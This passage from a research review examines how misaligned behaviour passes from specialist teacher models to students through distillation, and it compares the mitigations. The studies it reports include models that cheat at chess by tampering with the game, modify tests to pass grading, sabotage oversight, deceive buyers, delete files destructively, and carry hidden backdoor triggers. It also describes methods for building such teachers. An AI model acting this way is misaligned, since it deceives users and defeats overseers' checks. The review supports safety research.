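The SFT and off-policy channels use the same teacher-written answers, but the off-policy student also trains on the teacher's probability for every possible token. The on-policy channel works like the simplest version of MOPD, in which the teacher scores only the tokens the student wrote. *Motif 3* used the same signal for its seven specialists, although its software could have used the full distribution.

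The main comparison used four Llama-3.1-8B teachers, trained on advice or critique in medicine or sports. On those four cells, the original model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time and the teachers 83.3%. The share of the teacher's excess that reached the student is

share = (student − original) / (teacher − original)

For on-policy distillation on everyday prompts, this is (67.2 − 6.7) / (83.3 − 6.7), or 79%. The table also shows a second experiment that used mathematics problems instead of everyday prompts.

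| Channel | Everyday prompts | Share passed | Mathematics problems | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.6% | 66% | 25.6% | 25% |
| Off-policy, full distribution | 71.5% | 85% | 31.8% | 33% |
| On-policy | 67.2% | 79% | 24.5% | 23% |

The team also trained teachers on all 12 cells and tested the students on all 12, using everyday prompts. The rates are lower because this average includes summaries, where misalignment was rarer:

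| Model | Teacher | SFT | Off-policy | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1% | 29.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.8% | 27.1% | 39.7% | 38.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 46.5% | 26.3% | 36.0% | 36.5% |

SFT is the weakest channel for every model, and the other two are too close to rank. Askin and colleagues suggest that SFT is weaker because it shows the student only one token at each position, while the full distribution also shows what else the teacher might have written. On-policy distillation lacks the full distribution too, but the teacher scores text the student produces and continues to do so as the student changes.

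A developer who switches from fine-tuning on specialists' answers to on-policy distillation may therefore pass on more of a specialist's misalignment. The figures are probably near the top of the range, since the team tried several learning rates and reported the best run for each method.

### Removing the student's bad answers

There was good reason to expect on-policy distillation to transfer less misalignment. An aligned student rarely writes anything bad, so the training might only amplify the few bad answers it already gives.

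Askin and colleagues tested this by judging the student's answers during training and discarding those that failed the 60-point filter before they could affect the weights. The filter removed 15% to 20% of the answers but made no real difference to misalignment. After three passes through the prompts, the misalignment rates with and without the filter were 39.6% and 39.3% for Llama, 37.6% and 36.8% for Qwen, and 33.8% and 34.4% for OLMo.

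The misalignment must therefore come largely from the teacher's scores on acceptable answers. Suppose a user asks whether to quit a job today, and the student's answer begins with "First" and goes on to suggest that the user check their savings. The student gives "First" a probability of 0.50, while the teacher, whose answers tend to encourage people to go ahead, gives it 0.05. The advantage is −2.30, so training makes the careful opening less likely and the student's other openings more likely. Any filter would let the student's answer through because it is harmless.

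Not every trait passes this way. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, told Llama-3.1-8B teachers to reason in Spanish and distilled them into Llama-3.2-1B. They varied whether the teacher or the student wrote the answers and whether training lowered forward or reverse KL divergence. The student mostly stayed in English when it wrote the answers and training lowered reverse KL. In the other three combinations, it switched almost completely to Spanish.

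Their explanation is that when an answer has begun in English, the teacher also predicts more English, whatever its instructions. Bad advice is different because a careful answer can turn reckless at many points. On-policy distillation may therefore block habits that depend on how an answer begins but transfer those that can appear anywhere in it. Shading the truth to please a buyer seems closer to the second kind. Piskorz and colleagues also used an instruction to create their teacher's behavior, while Askin and colleagues changed the teacher's weights.

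### What the teacher controls and what the data control

In SFT, the teacher both writes the text and provides the training signal, so SFT alone can't show which of the two matters. Distillation on the full distribution can separate them, because one model can write the answers while another scores them.

Askin and colleagues misaligned one copy of Qwen3-14B on medical tutoring and another on sports summaries. Both copies answered the same everyday prompts, and each then served as teacher on its own answers and on the other's. The last four columns show how often the student was misaligned in each test:

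| Teacher | Writer of the answers | Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | Medical advice | Finance tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | Medical tutoring | 65.2% | 25.8% | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | 61.5% | 26.5% | 76.0% | 42.8% |
| Sports summaries | Medical tutoring | 5.0% | 19.5% | 20.8% | 5.8% |
| Sports summaries | Sports summaries | 8.5% | 24.5% | 22.2% | 10.5% |

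Changing the teacher moves the misalignment rate in medical tutoring by more than 50 points, while changing the model that wrote the answers moves each rate by at most five, so the teacher determines where the misalignment appears. The writer has a larger effect in Llama, where a student of the finance-critique teacher was misaligned in 65.5% of finance critiques when that teacher had written the answers, but in 54.2% when a model misaligned on medical advice had written them.

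Useful skills seem to follow a similar rule. In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026), small students learned from a teacher with extra training even when the teacher could not solve any of the training problems. They did not benefit from a teacher trained by the same recipe as they were, even when that teacher solved every problem.

The training data control how much of the teacher's misalignment passes to the student. The run on mathematics used 7,500 problems and about twice as many updates as the run on everyday prompts, yet it transferred only a quarter to a third of the teacher's excess misalignment, probably because a worked solution has few places where a misaligned model and an aligned one would choose different tokens.

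A quarter is still a high rate for training on text about algebra. Mathematics practice alone can't explain it, at least in the two distillation channels. If the original model were the teacher, student and teacher would start with identical probabilities and the student would have nothing to learn, so the training signal comes entirely from what the bad advice changed in the teacher. In a separate run with 2,000 problems, off-policy distillation on the teacher's own solutions produced a rate of 28.0%. On the dataset's reference solutions, which no misaligned model had written, the rate was still 21.8%.

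This matters for the confinement argument because MOPD sends a mathematics specialist only mathematics prompts. Suppose a competitive specialist lies in 10% of its answers to customers and the student in 2%. If the on-policy shares for Llama applied here, teaching on mathematics alone would raise the student's rate to about 4%, and teaching on everyday conversation to about 8%. Nobody has shown that the shares hold for rarer traits, but they suggest that limiting a specialist to narrow prompts gives real but incomplete protection.

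A developer also can't judge the risk from the teacher's behaviour. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned teachers on invented documents to give them a preference for bears. When they moved the statements about bears from the end of each document to the start, the teacher's preference was about as strong, but on-policy distillation passed on much less of it. They also found that a few hundred distinct texts, reused many times, produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 did, so using a small set of prompts doesn't prevent transfer.

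### Spread across topics and across tasks

Misalignment spread more easily across topics than across kinds of task, both in the fine-tuned models and in their students. The Llama student of the medical-advice teacher gave misaligned answers to 85.8% of medical-advice prompts. The rate was 63.5% when the topic changed to finance and the task stayed the same, but 18.0% when the task changed to summarising and the topic stayed medical.

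The rule has exceptions. In the table above, the student of the medical-tutoring teacher did worse in medical advice than in finance tutoring. Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spreads readily between advice and tutoring, possibly because both can involve telling the user what to do.

Misalignment differs between tasks partly because some give the model more room to answer badly. A summary has to follow its source, while an open question about a risky investment leaves plenty of room for a bad recommendation. Prompts that a language model rated as leaving more room tended to draw more misaligned answers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that emergent misalignment varied across questions, and could partly predict a model's scores from its activations before the bad fine-tuning.

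To control for opportunity, Askin and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on artificial sequences where both an aligned and a misaligned answer were always available. In a typical task, the aligned answer was the last item in the sequence and the misaligned answer was the first. The team could also set exactly how similar two domains or two tasks were, and task similarity again mattered more than domain similarity. Misalignment also spread further from tasks the model had learned well. This hints at a problem for anyone who trains specialists, although naming the first item in a list is not harmful in itself.

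A habit that a competitive specialist learns while persuading people would presumably show up when it persuades on any subject. Wei and colleagues' courtroom model fits this, since it also invented more facts when promoting a house viewing. A developer who tests for deception in medicine, finance and law only by asking for advice could miss most of it.

### Repair by an aligned teacher

Askin and colleagues then ran the experiment in reverse, using the original chat model to teach misaligned students on everyday prompts with no filtering. All three kinds of distillation reduced misalignment to roughly the original model's level. Off-policy distillation cut Llama's misalignment rate on advice and critique in medicine and finance from 75.3% to 0.4%, and Qwen's from 70.1% to 0.6%.

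The aligned teacher reduced misalignment even when the text was harmful. The team had this teacher, the original model, score 800 of the harmful answers that had misaligned each student, and misalignment rates fell to 3.3% for Llama and 0.4% for Qwen.

The students thus picked up almost all of their teachers' good behaviour but only some of the bad. Askin and colleagues suspect that this happened because the models had extensive safety training before being misaligned. A student that started without such training might not recover so easily.

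These results suggest that a pipeline should distill from the alignment teacher last, because distilling from a misaligned specialist afterward could undo the alignment. However, the alignment teacher here was the original model, so the repair may have reversed everything the student had learned since. The team did not measure whether the student kept any of its skills.

Many pipelines have no last teacher. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an alignment expert and an agentic expert that teach side by side, and the type of task determines which one scores an answer. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) tested a similar arrangement on a Llama-2-7B model that had learned to write database queries and had been attacked with harmful data. The attacked model taught the queries while the original model taught safety. Harmful requests then succeeded 20.1% of the time in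 one prompt format and 2.4% in another. With a clean teacher for the queries, the figures were 25.3% and 2.4%, so the misaligned teacher did not make safety worse.

That is encouraging for MOPD, but the test measures only whether the model complies with harmful requests. Betley and colleagues' insecure-code models usually still refused such requests while giving malicious answers to innocent ones.

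Repairing a misaligned model can also leave more misalignment than ordinary tests detect. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations. Misaligned answers almost vanished from the ordinary tests, but were about ten times as common, at 0.41%, when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. The gap was much larger when they mixed good and bad data. With insecure code as 20% of the data, the rate stayed below 0.4% on ordinary prompts but reached 22.3% on code-like ones.

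A generalist distilled from several specialists, one of them misaligned, resembles the mixed case. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a sabotaged teacher that taught its student to behave harmfully when a prompt contained a trigger, while the student's refusals improved on prompts without it. For a specialist trained on games, the trigger might be any sign of a contest, such as a score or a named opponent. Tests of the generalist should include such prompts even after it has been trained with an aligned teacher.

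*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) warns that SFT can appear to cure misalignment faster than it does. A misaligned Qwen2.5-14B seemed to recover after only 40 good examples and then to resist further bad training, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and the model could be misaligned again. Such a length difference is less likely to explain the on-policy repair, where the student writes the answers itself.

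### How far this applies to competitive specialists

Askin and colleagues distilled language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the generalists that developers build this way. The problem could be worse in larger models, since Betley and colleagues found that emergent misalignment was stronger in more capable models.

The teachers are also unlike any that a developer would knowingly use. A basic test would catch a specialist that gives dangerous advice in at least half of its answers, but one that learned to deceive by competing might do so rarely, and only when deception helped it win. These teachers learned from written examples instead of competition, and their behavior isn't a competitive disposition, because telling a patient to stop their medication gains the model nothing.

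Two studies of reward hacking come somewhat closer, though neither involved an opponent. In one, cited by Betley and colleagues, training on reward hacking led to broader misalignment. The other, cited by Askin and colleagues, came from a production reinforcement learning pipeline, where filtering out the episodes of reward hacking did not remove the misalignment that followed.

Finally, each student in the main experiments had a single teacher, as in the owl experiment. In a real generalist, honest specialists might counteract the dishonest one. But this can't be assumed, because the mathematics result shows that a teacher's influence extends well beyond the prompts it scores, and this applies to the dishonest specialist as much as to the honest ones.

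## Cheating at chess: an agent's behaviour passed through number lists

In the distillation experiments so far, the students picked up favourite animals and a habit of giving bad advice, neither of which helps a model win. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested a trait much closer to a competitive disposition, a readiness to cheat at chess. The students cheated in more than half of their games after training only on lists of numbers.

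### Making a teacher that cheats

The game comes from ctfish, a benchmark in which a model plays against a chess engine. The model cannot beat the engine by playing honestly, so it can win only by tampering with the game.

The teacher was Qwen3.6-27B with a steering vector of 5,120 numbers in one layer. The team found the vector by trial and error. At each step they made 16 random changes to the current vector, played eight games with each version and moved the vector towards the changes that earned the most reward. The reward for one game was

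r = win + severity / 6

where win is 1 or 0, and severity is a score from 0 to 6 that a language model gave for how far the cheating went. A successful cheat earned 2, while a failed attempt with a severity of 3 earned 0.5. After 11 steps, or about 1,400 games, the steered model tried to cheat in nearly every game and won 90.6% of them.

### Training and testing the students

The steered teacher then continued short number sequences, and the team kept 100,000 replies that contained only numbers and separators. The students were copies of the original model without the vector. At each position in a list, they learned to match the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens, restricted to the 29 tokens that can appear in a valid list. The training text and probabilities therefore included no words about chess.

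Each student then played 64 games with the benchmark's ordinary prompt:

| Model | Games with attempted cheating | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Steered teacher | nearly all | 90.6% |
| Its students (average of three) | 58.3% | 43.2% |
| Untrained model | 10.9% | – |
| Control students | 7.3% at most | – |

The three students tried to cheat in 62.5%, 62.5% and 50.0% of their games. Since every win requires a successful cheat, about three quarters of their attempts worked.

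One control student trained on lists from the original model. It cheated no more than the untrained model, which rules out the possibility that fine-tuning on numbers in itself worsens a model's behaviour. Three other control students learned from teachers with random steering vectors of the same strength. They didn't cheat more either, so an arbitrary disturbance to the teacher's activations doesn't explain the effect. However, no control teacher had a vector tuned for some other purpose, such as persistence. The students that cheated more may therefore have acquired a general tendency to reach a goal by any available means, rather than a specific tendency to cheat.

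With only 64 games, each rate is rough. Its standard error is

√( p(1 − p) / 64 )

which comes to about 6 percentage points when p is 50%. A 95% interval runs from 38% to 62% for the student that cheated least, and from 5% to 21% for the untrained model. These ranges are far apart, so the main result is not a fluke of sampling. The gap between the best and worst students is only eight games, though, and could easily be chance.

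The three students also shared one teacher, so their agreement is weak evidence about what a different cheating teacher would pass on. Even new lists from the same teacher might give a different result. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the random seed used to write the lists affected transfer much more than the seed used in training.

### Skills and conditional habits

Three companion experiments tested whether unrelated data can pass on something more complex than a preference. In the first, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher to imitate a tiny neural network with random weights that turns four whole numbers into four others. The network could not have appeared in any pretraining data, and the teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn it. The teacher then continued lists of words and answered everyday instructions. The team removed digits and task-related words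 from both the text and the probabilities.

They scored the student's predictions with

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and one that always gives the average answer scores 0. The student scored 0.38, which beats the best linear formula (0.27), so it had learned part of the network's more complicated behaviour. But this was the best of three attempts with different networks, and in the other two the students scored 0.21 and 0.25, slightly below the linear formula.

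The second experiment used a skill the student already had, but only weakly: counting how often a letter occurs in a list of words. The student trained only on the text of the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions, without any probabilities. Its accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%. Limiting LoRA to the attention layers of both teacher and student raised the student's accuracy to 59.8%. A student based on a different model, Nemotron, did not improve.

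In the third case, the teacher answered in French whenever the prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. Students trained on its number lists learned both the behaviour and its condition, responding in French to 23.5% of prompts with a female name and to none of the others. This case is the most relevant of the three because a competitive specialist might lie only when lying helps it win.

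But the conditional habit was fragile. The rate ranged from 15.0% to 38.8% across three students, each with its own teacher, and never exceeded 1.0% when the team applied the same kind of LoRA to all layers. The team also trained only on the half of the lists most characteristic of the teacher, which a developer would have little reason to do.

None of the students caught up with its teacher:

| What passed | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
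|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating a random network (R²) | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.27 (linear formula) |
| Counting letters | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% (untrained model) |
| French after a female name | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0.0% (male name) |
| Cheating at chess | nearly 100% | 58.3% | 10.9% (untrained model) |

The best letter-counting student acquired 48% of its teacher's gain, and the chess students acquired about half of their teacher's extra cheating. The experiments used different models and data, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that training on unrelated data transfers skills better than bad habits.

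The companion experiments are also evidence against the idea that students simply learn a steering vector, because a single vector in one layer didn't reproduce everything that can pass to a student. The best vector the team could train for counting letters reached 48.8% accuracy. It got nothing right when the count was higher than any in its training, whereas the best student got 11.1% right.

### From a steered teacher to a competitive specialist

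Like competitive training, the search for the cheating vector rewarded wins against an opponent, but it also rewarded cheating directly, even in lost games. Self-play doesn't reward cheating itself, so a specialist would learn to cheat only where cheating helped it win.

The vector was also active while the teacher wrote its number lists. A specialist that cheats only in contests might leave much fainter traces in its other answers. The French experiment shows that a conditional habit trained into the weights can leave a usable trace, but the transfer was weaker and less reliable than in the chess experiment. None of these teachers was trained with reinforcement learning on its own weights, as a specialist would be.

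Transfer also depends on whether the student learns from the teacher's token probabilities or only from its text. With text alone, the random-network skill did not transfer at all, although the students learned the answer format. Passing on the French habit took 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000, and the habit peaked at 17.0%. Dubiński and colleagues report no text-only version of the chess experiment. The chess result is therefore more worrying for a developer who distils from token probabilities, as DeepSeek did for V4, than for one who fine-tunes on specialists' answers, as DeepSeek did for V3.2. However, V4's student writes its own text during distillation, unlike the chess students.

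All the chess students were trained with LoRA, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes subliminal learning entirely to that method. That claim is probably too strong, because Tang and colleagues found transfer without LoRA, but it is a reason to doubt that the chess figures would hold in a full-scale training run.

The biggest gap is that the team tuned the vector and tested the students on the same task, ctfish, so the experiment can't show whether the students would cheat anywhere else. The untrained model already cheated in about one game in nine, so distillation strengthened an existing behaviour. Testing the same students on a coding task with a flawed checker, or on a customer's question where a lie would be convenient, would be far more informative than more games of chess.

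### Unsafe habits in tool-using agents

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained students on ordinary text and tested them on tasks that differed from those in the training data. To give the teacher a tendency to delete things, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 150 tasks where deleting a file or an account was the right response. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for harmless tasks such as generating a report. They filtered out every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "remove" or "purge", and trained a fresh copy of Llama on the rest.

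The test consisted of 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where the agent could either delete something or take a reversible step such as archiving it. In a second test, the agent's tool calls took effect and it could investigate before acting. One control student learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks. The other learned from a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks with each destructive tool replaced by a reversible one. All figures are percentages:

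| Model | Destructive first action, plan only | Destructive first action, tools active | Episodes ending in permanent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.2 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Control, random tasks | 16.4 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Control, reversible tools | 6.9 | 4.9 | 11.2 |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5 | 24.9 | 33.9 |

In the first test, even the controls, students of harmless teachers, became more destructive, probably because training on very short plans taught them to act immediately. This effect nearly disappeared when the agents could look before acting, but the effect of the deleting teacher remained. Compared with the stricter control, learning from the deleting teacher raised the rate of destructive first actions by about 20 percentage points.

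It is unclear how the habit passed. The filter removed between 39% and 84% of the teacher's plans, and in one run it removed every plan for 38 of the 60 prompts. The pattern of missing prompts might carry information that a developer could miss even after checking every remaining plan. But in larger models the filter removed little and the habit still passed. Copying the visible actions doesn't explain the transfer either, because the deleting teacher's remaining plans used milder actions than the control teacher's.

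A language model that audited the filtered plans removed only one of 1,200, and the students picked up the habit as before. They also kept their general abilities, so standard benchmarks would not have shown a developer anything wrong. They mostly obeyed explicit instructions not to delete, with violation rates of 0% to 3% in nearly every case, so a test with clear prohibitions would have missed most of the problem.

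The size of the effect is very uncertain. Three training runs gave rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%, and removing that single plan raised the 8.8% to 27.8%. An earlier version of *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* reported a deletion rate of 100%, against 5% for the untrained model. The lower figures come from a test with 100 tasks instead of 20. In a realistic benchmark of shell tasks, where the habit was setting file permissions too loosely, the student did so first in only 2 of 26 tasks, which Dang and colleagues consider too few to count as evidence.

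They also trained a teacher to be destructive only after a trigger phrase, and its students inherited none of this behaviour. The French experiment had a different result, but this teacher had learned its rule only weakly. Neither the chess teacher nor any of these teachers learned by competing, and deleting a file doesn't give an agent an advantage over anyone.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would be to train a model by competition, distil or merge it into a general model, and then check whether the general model deceives or cheats. A literature search up to early December 2026 found no such experiment, though several studies cover part of it.

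He and colleagues carried out the first part and tested for lying outside the contest. After training Qwen3-4B on hidden-role games, they put it through 290 conversations from AI-LieDar, a test in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a product's known defect. The table shows how it behaved, in percent of conversations:

| Stage of training | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright falsehood |
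|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.5 | 22.4 | 62.1 |
| After imitating winning players | 26.2 | 27.2 | 46.6 |
| After 180 updates of reinforcement learning | 20.8 | 39.1 | 40.1 |
| After 240 updates | 23.9 | 45.3 | 30.8 |

Rewarding wins replaced the model's outright falsehoods with partial lies, which conceal or evade, without making it significantly more or less truthful than it was after imitation. Inside the games, hidden players likewise stated known falsehoods less often (from 13% of their speeches to 7%) but accused players they knew to be innocent more often (from 22% to 40%). A reward for winning would be expected to favour this shift, because a false accusation is harder to disprove than a false statement of fact.

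This is the best available evidence that competitive training changes how a model deceives outside the contest. But it comes from one training run, and the same language model played the human and judged the answers. No control model received an equal amount of reinforcement learning on a task without opponents. The result suggests that tests of a generalist need to measure more than outright lies, because counting only those would have shown an improvement here.

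Other work covers the second part without the first. Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, used a teacher that behaved safely except when a hidden trigger appeared. With as little as 3% of the data poisoned, the trigger worked on the student in up to 70% of attempts. For merging, the nearest study is still Zhou and Rodolà's, whose models had learned from bad advice. In one of their merges, giving a strongly aligned partner a share of only 10% removed both the broad misalignment and the bad advice, so the outcome may depend as much on the other specialists as on the dangerous one. *Conflict-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation in Aligned Action Spaces for Cross-Game Generalization* (2026) applies MOPD to game-playing models, but aims to improve their play across games rather than their honesty.

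Everything needed for a direct test therefore already exists. A researcher could use the final model from He and colleagues as one teacher and the version from before reinforcement learning as the control, distil each into a separate copy of the original Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems, and run both students through AI-LieDar. Reinforcement learning raised partial lies by 18 points. If half of that increase passed to the student, the two students would differ by about 9 points, with a standard error of nearly 4 at 290 conversations per student. One pair of students would be just enough to detect that difference. If only a quarter passed, as happened when Askin and colleagues distilled on mathematics, the researcher would need several pairs or a much longer test.

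## Attempts to pass on the skill without the trait

The most obvious way to keep a specialist's bad habits out of the generalist is to discard the answers that show them. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tried this with reward hacking. They used reinforcement learning to train a model on coding tasks from the company's production training, and it learned to cheat the graders and became misaligned in ways that went beyond cheating. They then trained a fresh model on the first model's outputs, leaving out the episodes that contained a hack, but the fresh model still became misaligned.

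Other studies support the first half of this result. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, describes a version of o3-mini that learned to modify the tests that graded its code. By the end of training it hacked about 80% of the time. Its rates of deception and oversight sabotage rose during training, while a baseline model's fell. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), misalignment rose when a model began to hack but not in runs that never learned to hack, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the rise.

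These models had no opponent, but they learned to exploit a flaw in the grading, which is close to what a competitive specialist might learn. Filtering fails here because training changed the whole model, which also produced the answers that pass the filter. Filtering also failed when Cloud and colleagues kept only a misaligned teacher's correct mathematical reasoning.

Other remedies act earlier or later. Off-policy distillation allows all of them, but on-policy distillation and checkpoint merging limit or rule out some:

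| Where the remedy acts | Off-policy distillation | On-policy distillation | Checkpoint merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training of the specialist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training data | Yes | Mainly the prompts | No |
| Choice of student | Yes | Within narrow limits | No |
| Training of the student | Yes | Yes | No |
| Finished generalist | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Making the specialist safer

Inoculation prompting adds a sentence to the training prompts that requests or allows the bad behaviour. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried to stop a model from learning to hack tests by changing its fine-tuning prompts to ask for code that works only on the given test cases. In four settings, this kind of prompt reduced the unwanted behaviour without much loss of the wanted skill. The prompts that drew out the behaviour most strongly before training worked best, so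 a developer can compare candidate prompts without training a model on each one.

Explicitly asking for cheating in the training prompts probably works because it reduces how much the model has to change to fit the examples. Training a model on examples where it cheats after an ordinary request makes it more likely to cheat. When the request asks for cheating, the same answer only follows instructions, so training has less effect on how the model behaves when nobody asks it to cheat.

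The method also works in reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that it substantially reduced the wider misalignment, and Anthropic has used it in production training, according to Dubiński and colleagues. In *Shallow Beliefs*, inoculated models that learned to hack scored about the same as models that had never learned to. The same paper also tried to instil the permission through synthetic documents instead. The model came to believe that hacking is compatible with being aligned, and defended this view in debate, but the belief did not prevent the wider misalignment. The permission may have to be in the prompt when the model hacks.

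Inoculated models can still misbehave when a prompt resembles the inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on confidently wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that asked for obviously wrong answers. When they put the same prompt before unrelated questions, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own wrong answers, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's.

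Even a prompt that means the opposite of the training instruction can trigger the trait. In another experiment, ten GPT-4.1 models trained on examples that gave them a hidden Hitler persona, while instructed to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without the instruction, seven of the ten called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of answers, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. With the instruction, the rate was close to 100%. The persona also returned at substantial rates when the prompt told the models never to adopt an unexpected character.

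For a competitive specialist, the added sentence could explain that the buyers are simulated and that exaggeration is part of the exercise. Poker prompts already provide similar context because the rules allow bluffing. The developer would drop the sentence when using the specialist as a teacher. But a generalist could still inherit the habit of exaggerating when a prompt describes such an exercise, and a later prompt about a simulated buyer, or even one that forbids exaggeration, might trigger it.

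### Diluting and rewriting the text

A developer can clean a specialist's finished text only in off-policy distillation. Askin and colleagues filtered the student's own answers in on-policy distillation, but this made no real difference to their results.

Diluting the specialist's text with harmless text is easy, but it can hide a habit instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. Training a generalist on a competitive specialist's sales pitches, mixed with honest answers from other specialists, could similarly make it mislead people only when it is selling something.

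Rewriting could disturb the hidden patterns behind subliminal learning, but results are mixed. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* found that paraphrasing the prompts mostly suppresses transfer. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, however, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) paraphrased the prompts in a dataset of mathematical reasoning, and many of their students still acquired the trait. The first paper also found that mixing data from several teachers mostly suppresses transfer, which is encouraging for pipelines with many specialists.

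The choice of model to do the rewriting also matters. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had GPT-4.1 nano, told to love a certain animal, paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. A second model discarded any paraphrase that strayed from the original meaning. Students trained on the dolphin-loving model's paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students trained on a neutral model's paraphrases. The equivalent gain for eagles was 11.1 points, and the gains for wolves and elephants were between 2 and 3 points. The gain for owls was not statistically significant.

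The content of the sentences had little effect. When the dolphin-loving model paraphrased sentences that called dolphins vicious or ugly, its students still gained 18.1 points. Blank and colleagues replicated this kind of transfer with a preference for tigers in Llama-3.1-8B and traced it to a single steering vector.

A competitive specialist therefore shouldn't paraphrase its own answers or anyone else's. A neutral model would be a better choice, but not a complete defence. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that rewriting every answer with a different model only partly reduced the effect of deliberately poisoned data. Rewriting could also damage the skill. Gisler and colleagues' sentences taught no skill, so their experiment couldn't measure how much paraphrasing would damage a long mathematical argument.

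### A student with a different start

A developer can also suppress the bad behaviour in the specialist, then use that specialist to teach a student that never had the behaviour. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on abilities in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. Unlearning methods can make a model stop using an ability, but a few steps of fine-tuning usually bring it back.

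Lee and colleagues trained one small model on English and Korean text, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model and a new, randomly initialized network to match the English-only model's outputs. Both matched them almost perfectly, on Korean text as well as English. But when the team fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model recovered the language quickly, while the new one learned it about as slowly as the English-only model did.

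The two students behaved alike but differed in what their weights contained. Distillation only requires the student's outputs to match the teacher's. A student that can already use Korean can match them by suppressing that ability, and nothing in the training forces it to erase the underlying connections. The new student has no such connections, and training it to match a teacher that never uses Korean does little to create them.

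In practice nobody has a perfect teacher, so the team also used bilingual models whose Korean they had suppressed with standard unlearning methods. New students distilled from these models again relearned Korean much more slowly than the suppressed models did.

A new student has to learn everything else from scratch too. To save compute, Lee and colleagues damaged the suppressed model's weights instead of replacing them, and then repaired the damaged copy by distillation from the undamaged one:

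damaged weights = (1 − α) · suppressed weights + α · β · N

N is random noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains a little noise. A larger α makes the ability harder to recover, but the repair takes longer. At the strongest setting, the repaired model resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and took 60% to 80% as much compute.

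That is still far too much for most developers to spend on one specialist's unwanted trait. A version that needed less compute shrank the weights of Gemma-2-2B by a quarter and repaired them on relatively little text. The resulting model scored 4.88% lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and Lee and colleagues attribute the loss to the short repair.

The method suits off-policy distillation, where the student trains on the specialist's answers. A new network writes gibberish, so it would learn little from having a specialist score its answers. It also can't be merged with the specialist, because merging requires a common ancestor. A developer could instead damage and repair only the specialist, then use it to teach an ordinary student. It is unclear whether the repaired specialist would remain close enough to the student for MOPD.

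Dispositions may also be harder to separate than abilities. Korean is easy to separate from English, but working out when a bluff will succeed may use the same reasoning that the developer wants to keep. The team already found separation harder in its arithmetic experiment, where it tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. One unlearning method cut accuracy on the unwanted operations to 6.8% but left accuracy on the wanted ones at only 62%, and distilling from that model gave weaker protection.

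If subliminal learning is the only concern, the student can come from a different model family than the teacher. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* tested this with number lists from malicious teachers. A Qwen student gave malicious answers 45.2% of the time after learning from a Qwen teacher, 0.4% after a Llama teacher and never after a Gemma teacher. This option suits off-policy distillation best, given the collapse that Ma and colleagues saw with an outside teacher.

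### Restraining the student during training

Developers who want to keep a same-origin student can change how it trains. Yanagisawa and colleagues propose liminal training, which penalises the student for moving away from its starting model early on:

loss = SFT loss + λ · KL(starting model ‖ student)

Training makes three passes through the data. The penalty weight λ is 1 during the first pass, then falls steadily to 0.5 after the second and 0 at the end. The idea is that students often pick up the trait early, so the penalty should be strongest then and weaken later to leave room for the skill.

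The team tested five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The teachers loved a certain animal and wrote out solutions to school mathematics problems. The table shows the average change in percentage points, and the last two rows give the models with the largest trait and the largest loss of skill:

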